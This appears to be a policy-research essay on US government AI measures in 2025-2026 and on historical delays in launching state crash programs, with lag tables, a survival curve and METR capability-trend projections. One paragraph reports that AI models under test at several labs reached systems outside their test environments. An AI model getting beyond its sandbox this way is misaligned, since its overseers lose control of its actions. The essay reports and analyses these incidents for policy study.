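On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Secretary of Energy is to connect federal datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models on scientific data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

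The order set a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

| Deadline | Date | What the Secretary of Energy had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing resources |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
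| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

Only the last of these involves a working product, and the Secretary is only required to "seek" to demonstrate it. The order provided no money, and seven passages in it make the work depend on available appropriations.

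The first large sum came 240 days after the order, on July 22, 2026. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is an average of about $18 million per project.

It is unclear how much of the $5 billion was new money and how much the agencies had spent by December. A commitment can include money Congress had already given an agency for research, and agencies usually pay for projects over several years. The stopgap budget may also have delayed any project that had received no money by September 30, the end of fiscal 2026.

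### Is Genesis a Manhattan Project?

Genesis is much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas estimate that a program of that size would cost about $80 billion a year in 2020 terms, so Genesis would be about a sixteenth as large even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year. Genesis also has no clear goal and no priority over other work, which matters more than its size.

Doubling the productivity of science is a broad aim, and people would struggle to agree on when it had been achieved. Each of the 278 project teams may have something specific to deliver, but no single result would show whether the whole program had worked. The order also gives the projects no priority for chips, electricity or staff.

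Genesis more closely resembles the early years of the atomic program, when the government funded scattered research contracts and had not decided to build anything. Genesis could likewise become the basis of something larger. A president who wanted a crash program would already have a platform, partners and an official in charge, which could save months. But despite its ambitious slogan, Genesis is so far a large research program that aims to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI.

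Its launch lag can't be measured either, because there is no clear trigger. Trump justified the order by citing a "race for global technology dominance" rather than any particular warning or event. The only measurable delay is the eight months between the order and the commitments.

### Mythos and the June order

The American response to AI-enabled hacking has a clearer starting point, which is the AI company Anthropic's unveiling of Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The model could find major flaws in software. Amid alarm about what attackers might do with it, Anthropic at first gave access only to a small group that included large technology and Wall Street companies. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently met with financial executives to discuss the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive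 Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Mythos is best counted as a warning rather than a shock, because officials learned of the danger before a major attack had made it obvious to voters.

On June 2, about eight weeks later, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The timing alone does not prove that Mythos prompted it. Neither the order nor the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, names an AI model. Both refer only in general terms to the security problems that come with more capable AI.

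Press reports do connect the order to Mythos. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that officials drafted the order because of the risks from new models such as Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos sped up policy work that was already under way. The second account fits the record better, because the White House had published a national cyber strategy and a framework for AI legislation in March. If it is right, officials had a head start and took eight weeks to finish the order.

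Officials could have finished the AI security order sooner. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained privately about slow progress and said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was not moving quickly enough. On May 20 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The ceremony was called off after a few last-minute calls, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

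Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version of the order. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the government asked companies in an earlier draft for access to advanced models 90 days before release, but shortened this to about a month in the final order. So part of the eight-week lag was spent making the order acceptable to people who wanted at most a limited one.

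### What was binding and what was voluntary

The June 2 order bound federal agencies but not AI companies. Several agencies had 30 days to prioritize defending their own computer systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share information about software flaws and fix them. Intelligence and security officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorize any requirement for a license or advance approval.

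It also provided no new money. The White House budget office was to check whether existing grant programs had funds available for people developing AI tools to find software flaws.

Officials met the 60-day deadline, finishing the framework by August 1, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They reviewed it with AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. The government thus went from a new model to a finished procedure for testing such models in about four months. Existing staff could write the procedure, and companies did not have to follow it.

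Other steps took less time. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in early May, a month before the order, the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, which disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune, this effectively took them off the market until the company and the government had strengthened their security. *The Mythos moment and the reordering of AI governance*, published by AEI, a conservative think tank, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime".

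The export controls are the best evidence that the US government can act on AI quickly and forcefully. But Commerce was using its existing powers and staff to stop a company from doing something, which a government can do in a day. Building its own model would take the government far longer, and in the spring of 2026 officials were still asking Anthropic for wider access to Mythos so that federal agencies could test their own networks.

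### Buying AI for national security

Trump also signed a memorandum in June on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the agencies are to adopt the most advanced models quickly and buy them from several vendors. Companies need prior approval to disable or alter an AI system that the military depends on. The memorandum calls for a reserve of outside experts and for new high-security computing facilities that can run future AI systems at scale.

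The official reasons for the memorandum are growing demand for AI and the danger of depending on one supplier, a danger the White House blames on the Biden administration's policy. Neither Mythos nor any other model appears in the fact sheet, so there is no good basis for calling the memorandum a response to one. In May, before the memorandum, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks.

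The computing facilities are the part most relevant to a future crash program, because a state that wanted to train its own models would need similar ones. But the White House gives no budget or completion date for them. It describes them as places to run AI systems, and for now it plans to buy those systems from companies.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order did not start a crash program, though its title could easily be mistaken for the start of one. The new term covers exactly the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*. Kratsios had 60 days to draft legislation on the definition.

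The order took about a week. Trump had proposed the name "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between that name and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won nearly two-thirds of the vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order refers to AI's growing capabilities, but no particular model seems to have prompted it. More than two months later, some agencies were still using "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), even though the change required no new equipment and hardly any money.

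The same day, Trump signed an accord with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It calls for four layers of checks on the most advanced models: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

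This time the likely cause was a series of accidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models do not gain access to systems "in unintended ways". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to these failures. All three companies had reported at least one incident by August 6, so the lag was at least 54 days. The government got a promise from the companies to police themselves, though the text leaves room for laws later.

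### Is any government trying to build AGI?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of a state crash program to build AGI in the United States or China. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a US program in November 2024. A US bill introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence. Neither proposal has become law.

The new official vocabulary makes it harder to tell. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the country as in a race for super intelligence that it intends to win. The site lists the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centers, exports of American technology, and school programs that include a student competition. None of these is a project to build a system smarter than people. The export initiative dates from July 2025, more than a year before the change of name,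 and now appears as "The American SI Stack".

China's national plan is also mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" policy that its cabinet issued in August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Chinese state also invests heavily in chips and AI companies. This investment could help a later crash program, but it is industrial policy spread over many firms and goals.

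A secret AGI program is possible. Few Americans knew about the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, and an outsider in 1942 would have found no public evidence of it. An AGI program would be hard to hide at full scale, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many researchers whose colleagues would notice they were gone. It would be much easier to hide in its first months, when it might be only an office and a classified budget line. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a full-scale program, but weaker evidence against one that has just begun.

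### Fast orders, slow money

The table counts each lag from the trigger to the order or agreement, except where it gives another date.

| Measure | Trigger | Lag | Money | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI taskforce | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | 145 days to the money, 200 to a head | £100 million | No |
| Genesis Mission | No dated trigger | 240 days from order to commitments | Over $5 billion committed; new share unclear | No |
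| Cybersecurity order, June 2, 2026 | Mythos, early April 2026 | About 8 weeks | No new money | No |
| Export controls, June 12, 2026 | Not established | Not dated | Not needed | Yes |
| National security memorandum, June 2026 | No dated trigger | Not dated | No sum given | Only through government contracts |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 29, 2026 | Trump's UN speech | About 1 week | None | No |
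| Industry accord, September 29, 2026 | AI incidents, public by August 6, 2026 | At least 54 days | None | No |

When there was a clear trigger, the US government issued orders within one to eight weeks, about as fast as Roosevelt or Eisenhower acted. But it mostly ordered existing staff to write rules, share information or change a word. Genesis took eight months to go from an order to funding commitments, which may overlap with research that agencies would have funded anyway. Britain committed money faster because it needed relatively little and had a recent model to copy.

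Two cases are censored, so their lags are minimums. Genesis had money by July 2026, but there is no sign that it had reached full scale by early December, so its scale-up lag is at least four and a half months. A state AGI program had not started by then, as far as anyone outside government can tell, so its launch lag is at least 48 months from ChatGPT, 24 months from the commission's recommendation and 8 months from Mythos. The lag from ChatGPT is already longer than the 34 months between Einstein's letter reaching Roosevelt and the creation of the Manhattan District.

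These minimums do not imply that a government will launch a program. Germany was warned about the atomic bomb in 1939 and never built one. A government that can buy AI from private companies may see no reason to build its own.

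## The delays compared, and what explains them

In the cases compared here, governments typically took about two years to fund a crash program after a warning, but only about four months after a shock. The programs then took roughly two more years to reach full scale. The delays vary so much that these figures are only a rough guide.

The table gives each lag in months. A figure in parentheses uses a different trigger or start date, and the calculations below use the figure in front of it. The table leaves out the National Defense Education Act, Britain's AI taskforce and the Genesis Mission because none was a crash program.

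| Case | Launch lag from warning | Launch lag from shock | Scale-up lag | Funded program to first usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | 18 (38) | Funded before the war | 40 (20) | 18 to 20 |
| American radar | 5 | 5 | 20 to 32 | More than 3 |
| American atomic bomb | 34 (13) | 8 | 20 to 31 | 35 |
| German atomic bomb | At least 72, censored | No shock | None | None |
| Soviet atomic bomb | At least 35 | 0.5 | At least 33 | 48 |
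| Hydrogen bomb | At least 85 | 4 | At least 46 | 33 |
| Synthetic rubber | 36 (28) | 1 | 24 to 35 | 4 (13 to 15) |
| Penicillin | 24 | 19 | 8 to 24 | 15 months before funding |
| Explorer 1 | 30 | 1 | Not applicable | 3 |
| ARPA | 20 | 4 | Not applicable | 10 |
| NASA | Not dated | 12 | About 72 to 84 | 31 |
| Apollo | Not dated | 4 (46) | 35 to 46 | 95 |
| Synthetic fuels | Not dated | 17 (80) | At least 69, censored | About 46 |
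| Mine-resistant vehicles | 27 (24) | Not dated | 11 to 14 | 5 to 8 |
| Semiconductors | Not dated | 20 to 31 | At least 44, censored | About 29 |
| American COVID-19 vaccines | 3.5 | 2 | 9 to 11.5 | 7 |
| British COVID-19 vaccines | 3.5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| State AGI program | At least 24, censored | At least 48, censored | None | None |

Rubber has two figures in the last column because the date of its first usable result depends on how much rubber is required. *Time* dated the first synthetic rubber from the new program to May 1942, four months after the program was funded. The first large butadiene plant followed in February or April 1943. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025), an earlier version of Field's article, gives both dates.

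### Medians and ranges

A median is the middle value when the cases are in order, or the average of the middle two if the number of cases is even. It suits these data because one extreme delay has little effect on it. Explorer 1, ARPA and NASA all responded to Sputnik, so the calculations count them as one case, represented by ARPA, whose lag from the shock falls between the other two.

For the 11 completed cases with a dated warning, the launch lags in months are:

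3.5, 3.5, 5, 18, 20, **24**, 27, 34, 35, 36, 85

For the 12 completed cases with a dated shock, they are:

0.5, 1, 2, 2, 4, **4, 4**, 5, 8, 17, 19, 20

Many of the scale-up lags are ranges, so there are two medians, shown in bold. With the shorter end of each range, the lags for the nine completed cases are 8, 9, 10, 11, **20**, 20, 24, 35 and 40. With the longer end, they are 10, 11.5, 14, 24, **31**, 32, 35, 40 and 46.

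| Measure | Completed cases | Median | Range | Median with unfinished or undated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch lag from warning | 11 | 24 months | 3.5 to at least 85 | 27 months (13 cases) |
| Launch lag from shock | 12 | 4 months | 0.5 to between 20 and 31 | 4 months (13 cases) |
| Scale-up lag | 9 | 20 to 31 months | 8 to 46 | 24 to 35 months (13 cases) |
| Funded program to first usable result | 14 | 14 months | 15 months before funding to 95 after | No such cases |

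The medians in the last column include cases for which only a minimum delay is known. A median can still be calculated because a case with a long minimum belongs near the end of the list whatever its exact value. Including these cases changes the medians little because the table contains so few of them. The true medians are probably longer, since alarms that led to no program leave fewer records.

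### A survival curve by hand

A survival curve shows what share of alarms still have no program after a given time. Medical researchers use the same method to follow patients, some of whom are still alive when a study ends. Each time a program starts, the method multiplies the current share by the fraction of cases under observation that are still waiting. A censored case, in which observation ends before a program starts, counts as waiting until that point and then drops out of the calculation.

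The curve below starts with 13 warnings, made up of the 11 completed cases, the German atomic bomb and a state AGI program.

| Months after warning | What happens | Share still without a program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 alarms | 100% |
| 3.5 | Both vaccine programs start | 11/13 = 85% |
| 5 | American radar | 10/13 = 77% |
| 18 | British radar | 9/13 = 69% |
| 20 | ARPA | 8/13 = 62% |
| 24 | Penicillin | 7/13 = 54% |
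| Just after 24 | Observation of the AGI case ends, leaving 6 cases | 54% |
| 27 | Mine-resistant vehicles | 54% × 5/6 = 45% |
| 34 | American atomic bomb | 45% × 4/5 = 36% |
| 35 | Soviet atomic bomb | 36% × 3/4 = 27% |
| 36 | Synthetic rubber | 27% × 2/3 = 18% |
| 72 | Observation of the German case ends, leaving 1 case | 18% |
| 85 | Hydrogen bomb | 0% |

The curve first falls below 50% at 27 months, which is the median in the last column of the previous table. Three-quarters of the alarms had no program after a year, and just over half had none after two years.

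The right-hand end of the curve is much less reliable. It reaches zero only because the last case under observation happened to be the hydrogen bomb, which got a program. The method also assumes that a censored case would have had the same chance of a later launch as the others still waiting. That is doubtful for Germany, whose leaders had decided against a full program and then lost the war. If Germany is treated as a case that would never have launched a program, the curve cannot fall below one in 13, or 8%.

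### How much the numbers move

Small changes in method move the medians less than one might expect.

| Change | Median lag from warning | Median lag from shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 4 |
| Drop any one case | 22 to 25.5 | 4 |
| Count the American atomic bomb from the MAUD draft | 20 | 4 |
| Count British radar as funded only in August 1937 | 27 | 4 |
| Count Explorer 1, ARPA and NASA separately | 25.5 | 4 |
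| Count Apollo from Sputnik instead of Gagarin | 24 | 4.5 |
| Count rubber as funded only in May 1942 | 24 | 4.5 |

There is a good argument for dating the launch of the synthetic rubber program to five months after Pearl Harbor instead of five weeks. In July 1942, Time's *The Die Is Cast* complained that the government had done practically nothing effective about synthetic rubber during those five months. It described how Jesse Jones sent companies letters of intent and then often withdrew them by telegram, while the target rose from 120,000 tons in late December to 1,000,000 in June.

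Averages are far more sensitive to how a single case is dated. The 12 lags from a shock total about 86 months, an average of about 7. Counting the synthetic fuels program from the 1973 embargo instead of the Iranian revolution raises its lag from 17 months to 80 and the average to 12.

Probabilities estimated from these cases are also fragile. Eight of the 12 programs (67%) had funding within six months of the shock. Adding the AGI case lowers this to 8 of 13, or 62%. If the comparison has missed seven similar shocks that led to no program, the share drops to 8 of 20, or 40%. Nobody has a complete list of such shocks, so missing seven is plausible. Even if the 13 cases were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 36% to 82%.

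Mixing order dates with funding dates can also mislead. A Department of Energy chronology (2010) dates Roosevelt's approval of atomic bomb production to January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, but the Manhattan District and its construction money came almost seven months later. Using the January date for the bomb and funding dates for the other programs would make the bomb program look much faster than it was.

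A dozen or so chosen cases can therefore support an order-of-magnitude estimate. Once a shock has persuaded a government to start a program, funding it usually takes months rather than days or decades. Reaching full scale usually takes from under one year to about four. The cases cannot support a claim such as "there is a 62% chance of a program within six months", and they are even weaker evidence about whether the next shock will lead to a program at all.

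### A base rate for government control

The closest earlier attempt at a base rate is a study of who controls important technologies, meant to estimate how likely the US government is to control the first AGI. It uses a list, compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, of the equivalent of 27.5 technologies from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The government counts as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it.

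| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The fractions arise because governments shared control of some technologies with other parties. The analysis found no clear decline in government control over time, even though companies now do so much of the research.

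This base rate measures government control, not delay, and a government with more control doesn't always act sooner. The US government fully controlled the atomic bomb but took 34 months to fund it after Einstein's letter. It funded COVID-19 vaccines within four months of the warning but had little control over Pfizer's vaccine. The list also includes only technologies that someone succeeded in developing, so it can't show how often governments do nothing after a warning or start a program that fails.

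The analysis describes its figures as exploratory guesses and lists several weaknesses. The sample is small and omits important technologies such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some entries date an invention from a scientific breakthrough and others from a finished product, which affects who seems to have controlled it. The comparison between war and peace mostly contrasts 1914–1991 with the years before and after, so some other difference between those periods might explain the gap.

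The gap would also disappear if one wartime technology were relabeled as free of government control and one peacetime technology as under it. The shares would then be 4.37 of 15.5 and 3.33 of 12, or 28% each. The labels are uncertain enough for that to matter. A critic pointed out that the list treats the airplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers invented it privately, even though the government later directed much of the industry.

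### What explains fast and slow launches

War explains less of the speed than people might expect. Synthetic rubber had a funded program five weeks after Pearl Harbor, but penicillin took 19 months after the same attack. The five programs that followed shocks during the Second World War took a median of 5 months to launch (0.5, 1, 5, 8 and 19), and the other seven took a median of 4 (2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 17 and at least 20). War may have affected how much governments were willing to spend more than how soon they started.

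Roosevelt set up his committee of weapons scientists in 15 days partly because he had money he could spend without a new law. But Jesse Jones had far more money of this kind and still delayed synthetic rubber. Field writes that people in Washington who wanted money for a new program were commonly told, "You'd better see Jesse." Jones managed the money like a careful banker. When a fire in Fall River, Massachusetts, destroyed at least 15,000 long tons of the government's natural rubber in October 1941, he reportedly said, "Good thing we have it insured." Six months later, nobody could have replaced that rubber, even with the insurance money.

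The obvious explanation for the rubber delay is that one official, Jones, obstructed the program. In September 1940 he thought the plan for large synthetic plants was "reckless", and by late November he had gotten responsibility for the program moved to his own agency. A year later he stopped the engineering work on Standard Oil's butadiene plant. He told senators in 1942 that the government had found it could buy the raw material without building the plant, but did not say from whom. But obstruction does not explain the two-year delay to mine-resistant vehicles, since the staff handling the Marines' request thought armored Humvees had solved the problem.

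A single accountable head can speed up a program only if that person wants it to progress. Leslie Groves moved to acquire the Tennessee site within two days of taking command, but Lyman Briggs led the uranium work from the start and kept it small. Even an energetic head cannot remove every bottleneck. According to Time, William Jeffers reported as Rubber Director that 30% of the program was complete and the rest was due by the end of the year. Yet the three largest petroleum-based butadiene plants did not start until 1944.

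Earlier research matters more for how soon a program gets results than for how soon a government starts one. It made a great difference to COVID-19 vaccines. Gross and Sampat give the example of malaria, where OSRD was already paying for research when Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine, the usual treatment. But earlier research does not make a government act. Robert Watson-Watt thought every element of British radar had been available well before 1934, when the Air Ministry started looking for a new defense.

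Researchers looking for a substitute tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The troops ended up using atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, but in 1943 researchers judged it safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. The search also produced chloroquine, which became a very important treatment, but too late for the war.

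A proven method helped the Soviet Union, which launched its full bomb program two weeks after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. But a proven method doesn't guarantee a fast launch, and it isn't always necessary for one. South Africa had mine-resistant vehicles by the 1970s, yet the Pentagon took more than two years to act on the Marines' request for them. Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb four months after a shock, although nobody had a workable design. The lack of a design delayed the first test but not the start of the program.

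Existing factories mostly affect how quickly a program scales up. In January 1942 the War Production Board ordered whiskey distillers to switch 60% of their capacity to industrial alcohol, and butadiene plants that used alcohol were running well before the largest plants that used petroleum. The Manhattan Project is the clearest exception. It had to build an industry that did not exist, but it reached full scale in 20 to 31 months, at least as quickly as the rubber program. It had an enormous budget and could give its most urgent orders the highest priority rating. An existing factory can also delay a launch, as the Humvee factory did by making a second-best vehicle easy to buy.

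The cases can't show how much each of these seven explanations matters. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and the comparison has only 18 cases. Several explanations also tend to occur together. A war, for example, often brings both emergency money and a powerful director.

Still, in most of the quickest launches after a shock, an organization had already been working on the problem, a factor missing from the usual list. Georgy Flyorov's warning had led to Igor Kurchatov's laboratory, NASA had studied a Moon landing, and BARDA had staff who could sign vaccine contracts. The synthetic fuels and semiconductor programs each needed a new office and were among the slowest. Penicillin is again an exception, since government scientists were working on it before Pearl Harbor. But preparation is at least as good an explanation as war, and a government can arrange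 it in advance.

### What does not carry over from the Second World War

Gross and Sampat think OSRD is still a useful model for acute crises, especially those that create many problems at once, but they warn against copying it too closely. The Manhattan Project had a single goal and a single customer, the government, which would use the product itself. In their shorter article, they agree with earlier critics that the Manhattan Project may be a good model only for certain kinds of problem. Addressing climate change, for instance, requires millions of companies and households to adopt new technology, and many of them would have to replace equipment they already own.

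American science has also grown. OSRD could draw on hundreds of companies and dozens of universities, whereas today the United States alone has thousands of companies and nearly 300 active research universities. This gives a government far more expertise to use but makes the work harder to direct from one office, and much more of the expertise is now abroad.

In 1940 there was hardly any federal system for funding outside research, so Bush's staff could write their own rules, whereas a modern agency has to work within existing ones. During the pandemic, the National Institutes of Health was slow to switch to new problems, partly because it relied on scientists to propose projects and on other scientists to review them. Gross and Sampat suggest setting up emergency contracts in advance, or a special agency that a government could activate in a crisis. Some wartime methods would now be forbidden,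 such as the ways OSRD's medical contractors sometimes tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions.

Wartime researchers were also unusually willing to change what they worked on. The armed forces drafted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had a friend or relative in uniform. But by October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's research had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Given a credible threat, a well-connected organizer could evidently recruit most of a field's top scientists before the country entered the war.

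Gross and Sampat caution that many of the best accounts of OSRD come from people who helped run it, some of whom wanted to influence how the government funded science after the war. The dates and budgets in these accounts can be checked against contracts and orders, but it is harder to check their explanations of why the work went so quickly. Later governments have been most eager to copy the methods those explanations credit.

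## What the delays imply if AI advances quickly

A government that copied the best wartime methods would still need time to start a program, and AI companies are improving their models quickly. Someone who expects a state effort to come too late can argue as follows:

1. Governments have taken months to years to fund a crash program after a trigger, and about as long again to bring it to full scale.
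2. AI may change decisively within that time.
3. A state AI effort would face similar lags.
4. So a state effort that starts only after a trigger will probably come too late to matter.

The past cases support the claim about governments fairly well. After a shock, the median program took 4 months to get funding, and the median scale-up took another 20 to 31 months. Even the COVID-19 vaccine programs took about a year in all. It is less certain that AI will change decisively that soon, or that an AI program would take as long as the atomic bomb or synthetic rubber programs did.

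### How far AI could advance during a delay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks. If the trend held, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) during a delay of m months.

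| Delay | Doublings | Growth | Horizon, starting from 27 hours | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2-fold | 58 hours | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 270 hours (7 working weeks) | 3-fold |
| 32 months | 8.9 | 470-fold | 12,800 hours (6 working years) | 24-fold |

A crash program typically launches four months after a shock, though NASA took twelve months to open after Sputnik. Allowing another 28 months for scaling up, a program that launched in four months would reach full scale 32 months after the shock. On these numbers, if a government responded to a shock today, models could do tasks that take a person a week and a half by the time the program was funded, and tasks that take a person six years by the time it reached full scale.

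The last column shows how much the longest projection depends on the doubling time. In a January update, METR (2026) reported that its original tasks showed a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Even a 10% change in either direction would put the 32-month figure anywhere from 270-fold to 940-fold.

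### What the time horizon leaves out

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. The horizons are also uncertain because, as of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate.

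A model that can do tasks 470 times as long also isn't necessarily 470 times as capable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal units of improvement, as a thermometer has equal units of temperature. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

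Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff did rate newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems.

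AI may perform much worse in ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

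METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also studied more directly whether AI is speeding up AI research. It found that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI probably caused most of the speedup. At twice the earlier pace, AI advances as much during a four-month launch delay as it previously did in eight months. But outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

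Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. If that is right, a government that responded to a shock today could fund a program before then but probably not bring it to full scale. If Naam is right, the government would have at least another year and a half. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to become decisive, so the claim that AI will advance faster than a government can respond is plausible but unproven.

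### Taking over compute instead of building it

The best reason to doubt that an AI crash program would take as long as the earlier ones is that much of what it needs already exists. The Manhattan Project had to build an industry before it could build a bomb. A government that wanted AGI today would find trained researchers, working models and data centers already in place, though in private hands. It could try to bring privately owned AI chips under one state-directed project, an approach called compute consolidation.

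*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) estimates that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. The run would be about 500 times as large as the biggest one when the analysis was published, and 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023.

They reached this figure in two ways. One was to ask what the peak budget of the Apollo era would buy. NASA then received about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year in today's economy. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going to hardware and chips becoming 30% better value each year. That is equivalent to about $780 billion of 2025 chips. Each dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. They assumed that the chips would run at 40% of their top speed, that less precise arithmetic would double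 the speed, and that training would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

780 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other way was to project sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. This gave a total for the United States equal in computing power to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

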